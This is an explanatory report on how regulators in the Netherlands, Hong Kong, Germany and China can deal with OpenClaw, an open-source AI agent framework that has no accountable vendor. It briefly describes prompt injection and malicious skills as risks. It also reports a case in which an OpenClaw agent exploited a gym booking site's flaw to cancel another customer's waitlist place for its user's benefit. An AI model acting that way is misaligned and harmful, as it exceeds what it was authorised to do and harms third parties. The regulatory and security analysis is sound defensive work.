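# What regulators can do about open-source agent software with no accountable vendor

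## Agent software without a vendor, and how regulators usually act

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as reading files, running commands, fetching web pages and sending messages. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts, but it does not contain the model itself. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw, a prominent example, in November 2025 as free, open-source code that anyone may read, copy and change. No company sells it or is accountable for it, and a small non-profit foundation has looked after it since mid-2026.

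OpenClaw is awkward to regulate because product law mostly works through an accountable vendor. This is a person or company that supplies a product and can pay a fine or damages, and that an authority can find and order to change the product. Hardly anyone connected with OpenClaw fits that description, although many people and businesses supply something it needs.

### One task, followed through OpenClaw

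Suppose a user messages their OpenClaw agent on Telegram, asking it to move tomorrow's meeting with the accountant to Friday and let her know by email. The message passes through the servers of Telegram, which had no part in writing OpenClaw. On the machine where OpenClaw runs, a Telegram adapter picks the message up. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces what happens next. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway, the central process that authenticates connections and queues requests. The project's authors wrote both the adapter and the gateway. The machine may be a laptop at home or a server that the user rents from a cloud host.

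The message goes from the gateway to the agent runtime, the part of OpenClaw that manages the exchange with the model. The runtime combines standing instructions, stored memory, the earlier conversation, the new message and the instructions of any installed skills into one long text. A skill is an add-on that tells an agent how to do a task, in this case perhaps how to use a particular calendar. Strangers write many of these skills and share them through ClawHub, a public registry. As Suwansathit and colleagues point out, the runtime treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions. A skill author the user has never heard of can therefore influence what happens on the machine.

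The runtime then sends the whole text to a language model. This model usually belongs to a model provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that runs a model and sells access to it through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), guidance on OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, files and emails may go to the provider along with the user's message, without the user's knowledge. A user who dislikes this can remove the model provider from the chain by switching to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and running it at home.

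The model outputs text, which may include a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as search the calendar. OpenClaw, not the model, carries out the request, either inside the runtime or through a separate process that can run commands on the user's machine, and returns the result to the model as text. The model may then output more tool calls, such as one to change the entry or write to the accountant, until it produces a final reply, which reaches the user through Telegram. *Agent loop*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, describes the same sequence in more technical terms.

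Every step also involves a deployer, the person or organisation that installs an agent, gives it access and sets it to work. For a private user, deployer and user are the same person. The deployer chooses the model, the skills and the accounts, and decides whether the agent must ask before it acts. Most deployers presumably leave many of these settings at their defaults, so the defaults matter a great deal. OpenClaw's defaults are strict about who can reach the agent but lax about what it may do. OpenClaw's *Security* calls them conservative. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and an unknown person who writes to the agent usually gets a pairing code instead of an answer. However, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says that sandboxing, the practice of running commands in a closed-off environment, is off by default and that commands run without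 a prompt for approval.

Authorities worry about this combination because an agent has all the rights of the user account that installed it, unless someone restricts it. An attacker can turn those rights against the user through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or message that the agent mistakes for its user's orders. OpenClaw's own security guide describes this problem as "not solved". Agents may also harm people other than their users. In August 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking site and used it to cancel another customer's place on a waiting list, so that its own user moved up.

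### From weekend project to version 2.0

The software began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a link between WhatsApp and a language model. It was soon renamed Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic raised a trademark concern. According to OpenClaw's own history, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and took its present name on 30 January. In the announcement on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger wrote that the former weekend project now had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and had become too much for one person to maintain.

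It kept growing. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent frameworks, reports that the project had 250,829 stars on 3 March, more than any other software project on GitHub, and over 360,000 by late April. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a weak measure of use. The study also reports more than 3 million monthly users, but that figure is hard to check because nobody has to register a copy.

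In mid-February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that the OpenClaw project would live in a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote that it mattered to him that the code stay open source, and that OpenAI was already a sponsor (MacStories, *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*). One of the richest companies in the field therefore employs the founder and supports the project, but does not sell OpenClaw as its own product.

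Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. By OpenClaw's published count, 933 people contributed more than 16,000 changes to it, and 569 of them were first-time contributors. Those changes made up roughly half of all the changes the project had ever accepted, according to the news site TechSpot. Anyone trying to hold "the authors" responsible would be dealing with a group whose membership had largely changed within the year.

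### What a vendor does for a regulator

Suppose, by contrast, that a company sells a home camera with a flaw that lets strangers watch the picture. In the EU, a market surveillance authority (a national body that checks products and can order a supplier to correct, restrict or withdraw them) might begin by demanding technical documents and sales figures. It could then order the company to repair the flaw and, if the repair failed, to take the cameras back from shops and buyers. A company that refused would face a fine, and buyers who had suffered damage could sue. Authorities elsewhere have comparable powers. They seldom need all of them, because the company wants to keep selling cameras and knows that the authority can stop it.

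OpenClaw's developers release their code under the MIT licence. Anyone may use, copy, change, distribute and sell the software, as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay with it. The developers give no warranty and disclaim liability, but this disclaimer does not bind an authority and can hardly bind a stranger who never accepted the licence. The permission to copy matters more, because it allows anyone to make a fork, an independent copy of the code that others can develop and distribute. Li and colleagues name four forks that appeared within two weeks in early 2026 (NanoClaw, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and Nanobot), and they classify more than 50 derivatives altogether. Fortune (2026) reports that Steinberger, exhausted by the attention, came close to deleting the project. If he had, everyone with a copy could still have lawfully used, developed and distributed it.

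Of a regulator's usual powers, the power to demand information is weakened least when there is no vendor. An authority can read the source code and much of the developers' discussion without asking anyone, which is more than most companies would hand over. It can also study known flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues, for example, sorted 470 security advisories that researchers had filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. But there is no customer list, so nobody can tell the authority who runs the software, which version they run, or what they use it for.

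A regulator could order the maintainers, the people who approve changes to the main copy, to correct a fault. They already repair flaws without being ordered to; IMDA counted over 100 updates by late April 2026. But they may disagree with the regulator about what counts as a fault. OpenClaw's security guide describes running commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). A vendor who lost that argument with a regulator would have to give way, but a volunteer may be outside the regulator's reach. EU product rules, for instance, generally apply to those who supply a product in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer could also stop working on the software. Even if the maintainers complied, each deployer would still decide whether to install the new version, and could later reverse the setting or move to a fork.

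A recall makes little sense when there are no buyers to notify and nothing to send back. Legislators often scale fines to a company's turnover, so a fine would be very small for a project with no sales. An injured person may be able to sue a programmer, but a volunteer is unlikely to be able to pay much. An authority also cannot threaten to close the market to people who sell nothing there. IMDA gave sensible advice on OpenClaw, but it left the work to those who deploy it. It advised them to run the software on a separate device, give it its own accounts, and require human approval before it does anything irreversible.

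### Degrees of having no vendor

Free software projects vary in how close they come to having an accountable vendor, so it would be a mistake to treat them all alike.

Sometimes nobody can identify who wrote the software. This has never been true of OpenClaw itself, but it may be true of the skills that users add to it. Li and colleagues found that ClawHub's rules in early 2026 let anyone with a week-old GitHub account publish a skill. An authority that objects to a skill whose author is unknown must turn to whoever distributes or runs it.

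In other cases the author is known but lacks the resources to do what a vendor does. This was roughly Steinberger's position in January 2026. He had founded a software company before, his name was public, and regulators could have reached him by letter. But Fortune reports that he was acting as his own legal and security team, and he was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers. A demanding order would more likely have made him quit the project than made the software safer.

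A non-profit foundation gives an authority more to work with, because it has a legal address and officers who must reply to letters, and it can continue without any one person. OpenClaw gained a foundation in 2026. A foundation can change the main copy of the software and its defaults, and it can organise the handling of security reports. But it has no income from sales and no control over forks, so lawmakers can reasonably place only lighter duties on it than on a manufacturer.

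Finally, companies that sell products built on the code are vendors in the ordinary sense. Kilo, which hosts OpenClaw under the name KiloClaw, assured customers in *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* that the service's value did not depend on who employed Steinberger. Nvidia has NemoClaw, which IMDA mentions as a more secure version. An authority can deal with either company much as it would with the maker of the camera, but this reaches only that company's customers. If the rules made the commercial versions much more expensive or cumbersome, some of those customers might well go back to the free code, which has fewer safeguards.

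The same code can be in several of these situations at once. OpenClaw has a foundation, commercial hosts and untraceable skill authors, and an authority may get a different result with each.

An authority that finds no vendor can still act. It can warn the public or ban the software at work. It can put pressure on model providers and on intermediaries, which are the businesses the software depends on to reach users or to work, such as app stores, code hosts, cloud hosts and messaging services. It can also place duties on a foundation or on deployers, leave the courts to deal with any harm, or bring proceedings against the software's authors. Four questions help compare these measures.

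- Whom does the measure bind? A rule may be addressed to a person who has the power to change something, or merely to the one who is easiest to find.
- How much use does it reach? A ban in government offices leaves private laptops alone, and a duty on the foundation leaves the forks alone.
- How do people evade it? For OpenClaw the usual routes are another copy of the code, another host or another model, and they differ in the effort and skill they require.
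- What does it cost lawful users? Most people who run an agent want their meetings moved and their email answered, and a measure that blocks an attacker's copy may well block theirs.

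## Public warnings: the Dutch and Hong Kong notices on OpenClaw

On 12 February 2026, two weeks after OpenClaw took its present name, the Dutch data protection authority warned the public about it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) supervises how organisations in the Netherlands handle personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It saw major security risks in OpenClaw and similar agents, and urged people to keep them off systems that hold private or confidential data. It advised parents as well as users and organisations, presumably because a teenager can install free software on the family computer without asking.

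The AP also said that an organisation that processes personal data with an open-source agent has the same duties under the GDPR as one that uses a commercial product. It can enforce those duties itself, at least against organisations it knows about. It called for clarity that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers agents of this kind, but it depends on others to provide that clarity.

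### The Dutch government's answer

A few days earlier, on 6 February, Zwinkels, a Christian Democrat member of the Dutch lower house, had asked the government whether existing rules could deal with assistants that act on their own. The government replied almost twelve weeks later, on 29 April, and its reply appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026).

State Secretary Aerdts, answering for the government, shared the concerns. Users might lose control of what an assistant does and lose track of where their data goes. Attackers might take over accounts, and it might become unclear who is responsible for the assistant's actions. Aerdts repeated the AP's advice to keep experimental agents such as OpenClaw away from sensitive data and recommended great restraint in using them for now.

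Aerdts named three ways the AI Act applies. Agents in certain high-risk uses, such as assessing pupils or serving as a medical device, must meet strict requirements. Providers of agents that deal directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI system. The companies behind the most capable general-purpose models must identify and reduce systemic risks. Aerdts added that the Digital Services Act, which places duties on very large online platforms and search engines, might help where agents cause trouble on those platforms.

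This settles little for OpenClaw. Moving a meeting with an accountant is not a high-risk use, and the duty to deal with systemic risks falls on the model's developer. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system does fit an agent that sends emails by itself. But Aerdts did not say who OpenClaw's provider would be, or what the Act's exemption for open-source software would mean for it. The AP's advice was the only part of the answer that a private user could act on that day.

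### Hong Kong's advice

Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data issued its own alert on 16 March. PCPD (2026) gave three reasons why agents generally pose higher risks than chatbots. Agents usually have more access by default, including to files, emails, account credentials and data saved in the browser. A flaw in software with that much access endangers everything it can reach. Plugins or skills that nobody has properly reviewed may contain malicious code. The alert also mentioned that an agent can misread an instruction and, for example, delete all of a user's email.

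Its five recommendations, for organisations and the public alike, were more detailed than the Dutch advice:

- Give the agent only the access it needs for the task, and never an administrator account.
- Download the latest version from official channels, and avoid third-party versions.
- Separate the environment in which the agent runs from the rest of the machine, and control what the internet can reach.
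- Install skills with caution, check their code, and leave them alone if their safety remains in doubt.
- Keep assessing the risks, and consider leaving the final decision to a person where it may have a significant impact on someone.

The Dutch advice is easy to understand, but following it removes much of the reason for having an agent. An assistant that manages someone's email has to read that email, which is full of private data. The Hong Kong advice preserves more of the benefit but takes more expertise to follow. A private user who wants a separate environment has to change OpenClaw's defaults, and very few people can check a skill's code for malicious behavior. The recommendation to use the official version is sound for most people, but it also steers them away from every fork, including any designed to be safer.

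On the day of the alert, the Hong Kong government told its departments not to install OpenClaw, according to The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026). The technology secretary, Sun Dong, quoted by the public broadcaster RTHK (2026), spoke of computers on government networks and only suggested that other organisations and individuals take sufficient security measures. As an employer, the government could decide what ran on its own machines, but it had no comparable control over anyone else's.

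In August the commissioner followed up with guidance for organisations. The nine recommendations in PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026) follow the duties in Hong Kong's privacy ordinance and draw on security guidelines that a mainland Chinese standards committee published in July. The commissioner advises organisations to limit the data and systems that an agent can reach, tell people when an agent processes their data, and set a maximum period for keeping conversation histories and long-term memory. They should also be able to trace what the agent did, train their staff, and bind outside service providers by contract. The commissioner also recommends choosing systems designed to support people's rights to see and correct their data. A regulator might ask the vendor of an ordinary product to build in that support, but this software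 has no accountable vendor, so the customer has to look for it.

In the security checklist attached to the guidance, PCPD also tells organisations not to use agents that pose "significant and unreasonable security risks". A company that wants to use OpenClaw therefore has to judge for itself whether the software poses such risks.

Both authorities addressed their advice to deployers and did not require the maintainers to change any defaults. The advice reached some deployers more easily than others. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's IT office passed the warning on to its users in *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*, and the law firm Freshfields explained it to clients in *Agentic AI security risks* (2026). Someone who installs OpenClaw on a home computer has no IT office or law firm to pass on a warning, and probably hears of one through the news, if at all.

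### What a warning is in law

"Warning" has two meanings in data protection law. The GDPR requires every authority to raise public awareness of the risks of data processing, and the AP's notice on OpenClaw does this. The GDPR also lets an authority warn a particular organisation that its planned processing is likely to break the rules. This second kind of warning is a formal step in a case and needs an organisation to receive it.

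Hong Kong's PCPD announced both kinds of warning on the same day. One was the guidance on agents, which contained no finding of a breach by anyone. The other concerned three domestic helpers who had given their employers' names, addresses or telephone numbers to lenders without consent. The commissioner found that each had broken a specific principle of the ordinance, and sent each a warning letter requiring compliance in future.

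A general warning can still do considerable damage to the company it names. The limits on such warnings are clearest in Germany, where a company challenged one in court. On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned against antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer, so users have to be able to trust its maker. BSI (2022) reasoned that a Russian manufacturer might carry out attacks itself, be forced by the state to do so, or be misused by others without its knowledge. It did not point to a specific flaw in the code.

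In its FAQ, BSI recommended replacing Kaspersky's products, but it did not ban them. It told users to weigh up their own situation and asked them to keep their protection until they had an alternative. It gave companies the motto "Ablösen statt Abschalten" (replace, don't switch off). This is sensible, since a frightened user who deletes the antivirus program may end up less safe.

The legal basis was Section 7 of the act that governs the agency, which allows it to warn the public about security gaps, and to name the product and its maker if there are sufficient indications of a danger to IT security. Lawyers disagreed about whether Section 7 was a sufficient basis for the warning. Taylor Wessing (2022), a law firm, pointed out that the agency had no proof of a concrete threat from Kaspersky's products, and found it unclear which part of Section 7 the agency had relied on.

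Kaspersky's German subsidiary asked the administrative court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop and revoke the warning. The court refused on 1 April 2022, and the Higher Administrative Court in Münster dismissed the company's appeal on 28 April. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* reports that the Münster judges held the warning lawful under Section 7 because there were sufficient indications of a risk. BornCity's *OLG court ruling* reports that they also found the agency had not acted arbitrarily or from political motives, and had done no more than necessary. The agency therefore needed a well-founded forecast of danger, but did not have to wait for an attack.

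The company's remedies were limited. Because a warning forbids nothing, German law does not treat it as an administrative act, a binding decision that a person can ask a court to annul. In a 2023 teaching case from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck, an invented firm can instead sue for a retraction, relying on a claim to have the consequences of unlawful state action removed. No statute sets out this claim, but courts recognise it as customary law.

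Kaspersky went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to hear the complaint on 2 June 2022. In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022), the judges noted that the lower courts had made only a summary review, as is usual in urgent cases, and that the company could still bring full proceedings. They were not persuaded that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The company's figures for lost sales differed considerably from those it had given the lower courts, and it had also said that the war reduced its sales before the warning.

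A more recent case supports this. According to heise online's *BSI may criticize security concept as "conspicuous"*, a court said in early 2026 that anyone who challenges an official product assessment must show irreparable damage, such as targeted pillorying. The judges thought an organisation could often win back trust by publishing its own reply, which is realistic at least for a company with a press office.

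A separate dispute concerns how long a warning may stand. A new Section 13, in force since December 2025, requires the agency to remove a warning after six months unless sufficient indications of danger remain. In *Kaspersky-Warnung*, published in January 2026, Kaspersky's public affairs director for Europe, Michels, demanded that the agency apply the rule. He wrote that no incident in nearly four years had confirmed the agency's fears. He also wrote that the department in charge had proposed removing the warning, and he quoted minutes of a December 2025 meeting of the agency's leadership in which an official argued that withdrawing it would raise doubts for no reason. This is only Kaspersky's account, and the company was threatening a claim for damages at the time. But if the quotation is accurate, the agency was considering its own reputation as well as the danger. In February, heise online's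 *Kaspersky* described the warning as still the only public product warning the agency had ever issued.

### When there is no firm to sue

An agency with Germany's powers could easily justify a warning about OpenClaw by pointing to flaws that researchers have already documented. It would not have to speculate about a government pressuring a manufacturer. The question of trust, which decided the Kaspersky case, would be harder to frame because it would concern hundreds of contributors and an unknown number of skill authors instead of one company.

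It is much less clear who would take such an agency to court. The OpenClaw foundation might object to damage to its reputation, but it has no sales to lose. Kilo and other companies that sell hosted versions could lose sales, although a warning about OpenClaw need not name them. Users can ignore the warning, so they would probably struggle to show that it had infringed their rights.

The authority can therefore publish a warning quickly, with little risk of a lawsuit and without first finding anyone responsible for the software. But lawsuits and lobbying also correct mistakes. Journalists from Bayerischer Rundfunk and *Der Spiegel* investigated how the Kaspersky warning came about. B2B Cyber Security's *Research* reports that an IT security lawyer concluded from their findings that the agency had settled on the result first and looked for arguments afterwards. The courts still upheld the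 warning, but the agency had to defend it. Kaspersky has since sent the agency audit reports and new certificates, because it has a strong commercial reason to show that the warning is out of date.

Nobody has quite the same reason to do this for OpenClaw, and the software changes faster. Version 2.0 came out half a year after the Dutch warning, and it may have fixed some of the problems that worried the AP and created new ones. A rule like Section 13 works better here than a right to sue, because it requires the authority to review its warning even if no one complains.

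### What the counts of exposed copies can show

A warning is useful only if people act on it. Kaspersky's case offers at least some commercial evidence that they do. Michels put the damage to the company and its partners in the high hundreds of millions, though he had an interest in a large figure and the Constitutional Court had found the company's earlier figures inconsistent. Companies that sell software can still see when customers leave, but OpenClaw has no sales, so researchers have looked for other signs.

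One of them is the number of exposed instances, meaning running copies of the agent whose control interface anyone on the internet can reach. This number bears directly on Hong Kong's advice to strictly control whatever faces the internet. In March 2026 the security company ON2IT (2026) put it at more than 42,000, a figure it took from the trade publication CSO without explaining how the instances were counted. OpenClaw claimed three million users, a figure that Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) repeated in April, so there would be about one exposed copy for every seventy users. That is plausible, since a copy is exposed only if somebody has changed the default.

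Researchers usually produce such counts by contacting large numbers of internet addresses and looking for a characteristic reply, such as the title of OpenClaw's control page. The result depends heavily on the method. A search for one title would have missed copies that still used one of the software's earlier names. One scan may cover a single day, while another adds up every address seen over several weeks and counts a machine twice when its address changes. Some scans count every login page they can reach, and others count only the copies that let a stranger in. Forks can also inflate the total, as can decoys that researchers have set up to attract attackers.

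A rise or fall between counts from different scanners may therefore reflect only a change of method. Even counts made with a consistent method would not isolate the effect of a warning. In the weeks around the Dutch and Hong Kong notices, the maintainers were releasing updates, Chinese authorities were issuing their own warnings, and newspapers were covering the risks. New users were also arriving, so the total could have risen even if every Dutch user had followed the AP's advice.

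A better test would use one scanner and one method to compare the Netherlands with similar countries before and after 12 February. Even then, the notice could affect comparison countries such as Belgium, where people can read Dutch newspapers. Sending a notice to some people and not to others would measure its effect better.

### Telling people directly

Security researchers have done this several times. The best-known study concerns Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014, with a name, a logo and worldwide news coverage, but many servers were still vulnerable three weeks later. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues randomly divided the operators of about 150,000 of these servers into two groups. They emailed the first group's contacts immediately and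 the second group's later.

After eight days, operators who had received an email had repaired 39.5% of their machines, against 26.8% in the comparison group. The email thus raised the repair rate by almost half, although about 60% of the machines in the emailed group were still vulnerable. Everyone in the comparison group had been exposed to one of the most widely publicized warnings in the history of the internet, so the experiment measured what a direct message adds to a general one.

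In *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), Frank Li and colleagues studied some 760,000 cases in which Google had detected that attackers had taken over a website. Where Google only attached a warning to the site in its search results, 43.4% of owners cleaned it up. Where browsers also showed visitors a full-page warning and Google emailed the addresses in the domain's registration record, 54.6% did. Among owners who had registered with Google's service for webmasters and received a message there, over 75% did.

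Google had not assigned the owners to these groups at random. People who register for such a service probably look after their sites better than others do, so some of the difference must be due to the owners and not the message. Google also had a working address for these owners because they had signed up in advance, whereas people can run OpenClaw without signing up.

The third study gives the least hope that email can solve the problem. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin and colleagues worked with an internet provider whose customers had devices, such as cameras and routers, infected with the malicious program Mirai. A randomised trial and an observational study together covered 220 customers. The provider emailed some of them, told others nothing, and quarantined a third group by restricting their connections and showing them a page that explained the infection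 and how to remove it.

Within 14 days, 92% of the infections in the quarantine group had gone. Email alone had no observable effect compared with no notice. But between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared among people who had received no notice, perhaps partly because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory. If an authority had published a general warning about Mirai at the start of those two weeks and counted infections at the end, it could easily have attributed this decline to its warning. An authority may make the same mistake with OpenClaw, since people abandon experimental software when they get bored with it.

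The results on email may be compatible, because the recipients differed. Durumeric and colleagues wrote mostly to network operators, whose job includes dealing with such messages. Çetin and colleagues studied households, where an email about an infected camera may go unread or look like a scam. OpenClaw's users include both professionals and home users. An email would probably prompt many of the professionals to close an exposed interface, but fewer of the home users who installed the software by following a video tutorial.

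A direct notice has practical advantages over a general warning. It can identify the machine and the fault, give exact instructions, and avoid bothering people who have set up their agent safely. But the sender must first find the machine, and the law may restrict the search. In a submission to the German parliament on new cybersecurity legislation, BSI complained that it could test only a narrow range of publicly reachable systems for known flaws, mainly those of federal bodies, critical infrastructure and certain large companies. It asked for the power to scan every internet address in Germany so that it could warn those affected, and noted that most European states already allowed this.

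A scan would still miss a copy on a private laptop that accepts no outside connections, though that copy may still obey a malicious email. Authorities can contact organisations without scanning, as Hong Kong's commissioner did in a round of checks that began in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Hong Kong checks AI privacy compliance across sectors*, the commissioner examined how organisations from banks to restaurants handled personal data when they used AI and found no breach, but the checks covered only 60 organisations.

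Even when a scan finds an exposed copy, the authority usually has only its internet address. The cloud host or internet provider can identify the customer, pass on a message, and cut the connection if the customer does nothing.

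## Workplace bans and cloud hosts: China's response to OpenClaw

Chinese authorities first warned about OpenClaw on 5 February 2026, a week before the Dutch did. Over the next six weeks, they also told state-controlled organisations to keep the software off office computers and advised cloud hosts, whose servers run many copies of it, on how to secure those copies. Neither measure required help from Steinberger or the other maintainers.

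### From an advisory to notices at work

The first warning came from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, citing Reuters, reports that the ministry had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings. The ministry asked organisations to check which copies could be reached from the public internet and to strengthen authentication and access control, but it did not ban the software.

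CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, followed on 10 March. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Trivium China, *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy*, 2026). According to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026), the centre warned that weak default settings let an attacker who gets in take over the whole system. It also mentioned prompt injections that make the agent leak keys, and plugins that steal passwords.

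A day later, the ministry's platform for sharing information on software flaws published "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The platform had drafted them with security companies and agent providers. Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) reproduces the text. Like the advice Hong Kong gave five days later, it recommends using the latest official version, granting few permissions, and keeping the agent off the public internet. But it also has separate precautions for offices, software development, private life and financial trading. It advises trading firms, for example, to have a person review the agent's actions and to set up an emergency mechanism that can stop it.

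The Chinese advice on skills is easier to follow than Hong Kong's because it includes warning signs that non-programmers can recognize. It recommends checking a skill's code and refusing any skill that asks users to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password.

For offices, the platform advised against allowing unapproved agents on internal networks. On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to tell their superiors about existing installations, for security checks and possible removal. The report relied on unnamed sources. The warnings they described may have left room for approved exceptions, but an ordinary bank employee would probably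 have treated one as a ban.

A state research centre for industrial security then told manufacturers that, in principle, they should not give OpenClaw system-level permissions and must never connect it directly to industrial control networks. According to the centre's alert, in Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026), an agent that ignores an operator's instructions could halt a production line or damage equipment. On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly exposed to the internet (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026).

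On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China issued joint guidance with separate recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. They advised individuals to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine or container, which keeps it apart from the rest of the computer. They also advised against installing it on an everyday work computer, running it as administrator or letting it handle sensitive data. These recommendations combine the Dutch and Hong Kong advice and have the drawbacks of both.

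### The state as employer and owner

An employer can decide what runs on its own computers without showing that the software is unlawful or finding out who wrote it. The Hong Kong government used this power over its own departments in the same month. On the mainland, the state also owns large companies, so similar notices can reach many more employees.

China already had a policy on which AI systems officials should use. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, a translation of a guide from China's internet regulator, encourages government offices to use AI models but urges lower-level governments to adopt the same systems as their superiors. Other states also set rules on official use of AI. In October 2026, the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products, and China's commerce ministry objected (闫, 2026, *China firmly opposes US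 sanctions on Chinese AI companies*).

Workplace bans work fairly well against forks. An IT department that permits only approved software does not need to know whether an employee has installed OpenClaw, ZeroClaw or something released last week. A notice that names only OpenClaw is easier to get around for anyone who wants to read it literally.

Private devices are a bigger gap. An employee can run an agent on a laptop at home and give it access to a work email account. The employer then has no logs of what the agent does and may not know it exists. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) uses the term "shadow agent" when describing a later draft on copies that users install themselves. An order to report existing installations may help an employer find some of them, but employees who expect to be punished have a reason not to report them.

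The notices may have changed little at the banks. Banking professionals told Liao and Chen that internal bank networks already strictly restricted tools such as OpenClaw. But some brokerages had begun trying it for organising data, writing reports and automating research on trading strategies. A strict ban would end these experiments along with the careless installations, even at brokerages that run the agent on an isolated machine.

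Some public institutions set conditions on use instead of banning OpenClaw. *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, explains how users can check whether their copy is reachable from the campus network and how to block that access. It also advises them to protect it with a random token of at least 32 characters, run it under an account with limited permissions, and keep university passwords and confidential research data away from it. The university could not easily have enforced a ban, because students and researchers have their own machines.

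### What a cloud host can change

Cloud hosts can reach the students and small businesses that rent their servers, while notices to state bodies do not. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable*, an undated security advisory, reports that 45% of about 40,000 exposed instances, or roughly 18,000, were on Alibaba Cloud. It also reports "significant numbers" on Tencent Cloud and the American host DigitalOcean, but gives no percentages for them. The advisory recommends updating to a version from late January 2026 or later, so the count probably dates from February or soon after.

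The 45% figure is a share of exposed copies only, and Alibaba Cloud also has customers outside China. Still, if the count is roughly right, one company could reach almost half of the copies that were easiest to attack.

This concentration has practical causes. A rented server runs day and night, usually has a public internet address, and has to be reachable from wherever its user is. Chinese providers also made installation very easy. According to Liao and Chen, Tencent and the AI companies Moonshot and MiniMax all offered one-click deployment of OpenClaw.

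BeyondMachines blames a default setting that made OpenClaw accept connections from any network. The Ministry of Public Security's centre also criticised the defaults, and warned that remote access required no authentication. However, OpenClaw's documentation describes a gateway that, by default, accepts connections only from its own machine. The conflicting accounts may concern different versions, or copies that someone else had configured. Cloud installations often start from an image, a ready-made copy of a system with the software already installed, and whoever prepares the image can change the defaults.

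Cloud hosts give the regulator someone to talk to. Unlike a volunteer maintainer, a host that offers an OpenClaw image can change it for every new customer within hours, and it has a business licence, a legal department and a great deal to lose.

The guidance of 22 March was advisory and asked hosts for fairly general measures. Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026) lists security assessments and hardening of cloud hosts, built-in protection, and stronger defences for data and the supply chain (the outside components the software relies on).

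A host could do much more with the access it has. It could keep the port that OpenClaw uses closed until the customer opens it, refuse to start a copy that has no password, and scan its own address range for exposed instances. It could also restrict the connections of customers who ignored its messages. Judging by the Dutch experiment with infected cameras and routers, restricting connections would work much better than an email, but it would interrupt service for customers who had left a copy open by mistake and were using it for ordinary work.

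In *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now*, Alibaba Cloud at least warns its customers that attackers can use configuration errors or malicious plugins to steal credentials or take over the server. Customers can act on the warning in the company's control panel.

Closing a port does not stop OpenClaw from reading a web page that contains a prompt injection. Customers can also avoid a host's safeguards by installing OpenClaw themselves on an empty server, undoing the host's settings, moving to a foreign host, or buying a small computer and running it at home. But most people who chose one-click installation presumably wanted to avoid this kind of work, so safer images could protect many of them even if determined users went elsewhere.

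### Subsidies and commercial versions

While the central authorities issued these warnings, local governments were offering subsidies to build on OpenClaw. Liao and Chen report that a development zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in vouchers for computing power, and that Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) adds that Longgang offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies, and that Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses in robotics and industry.

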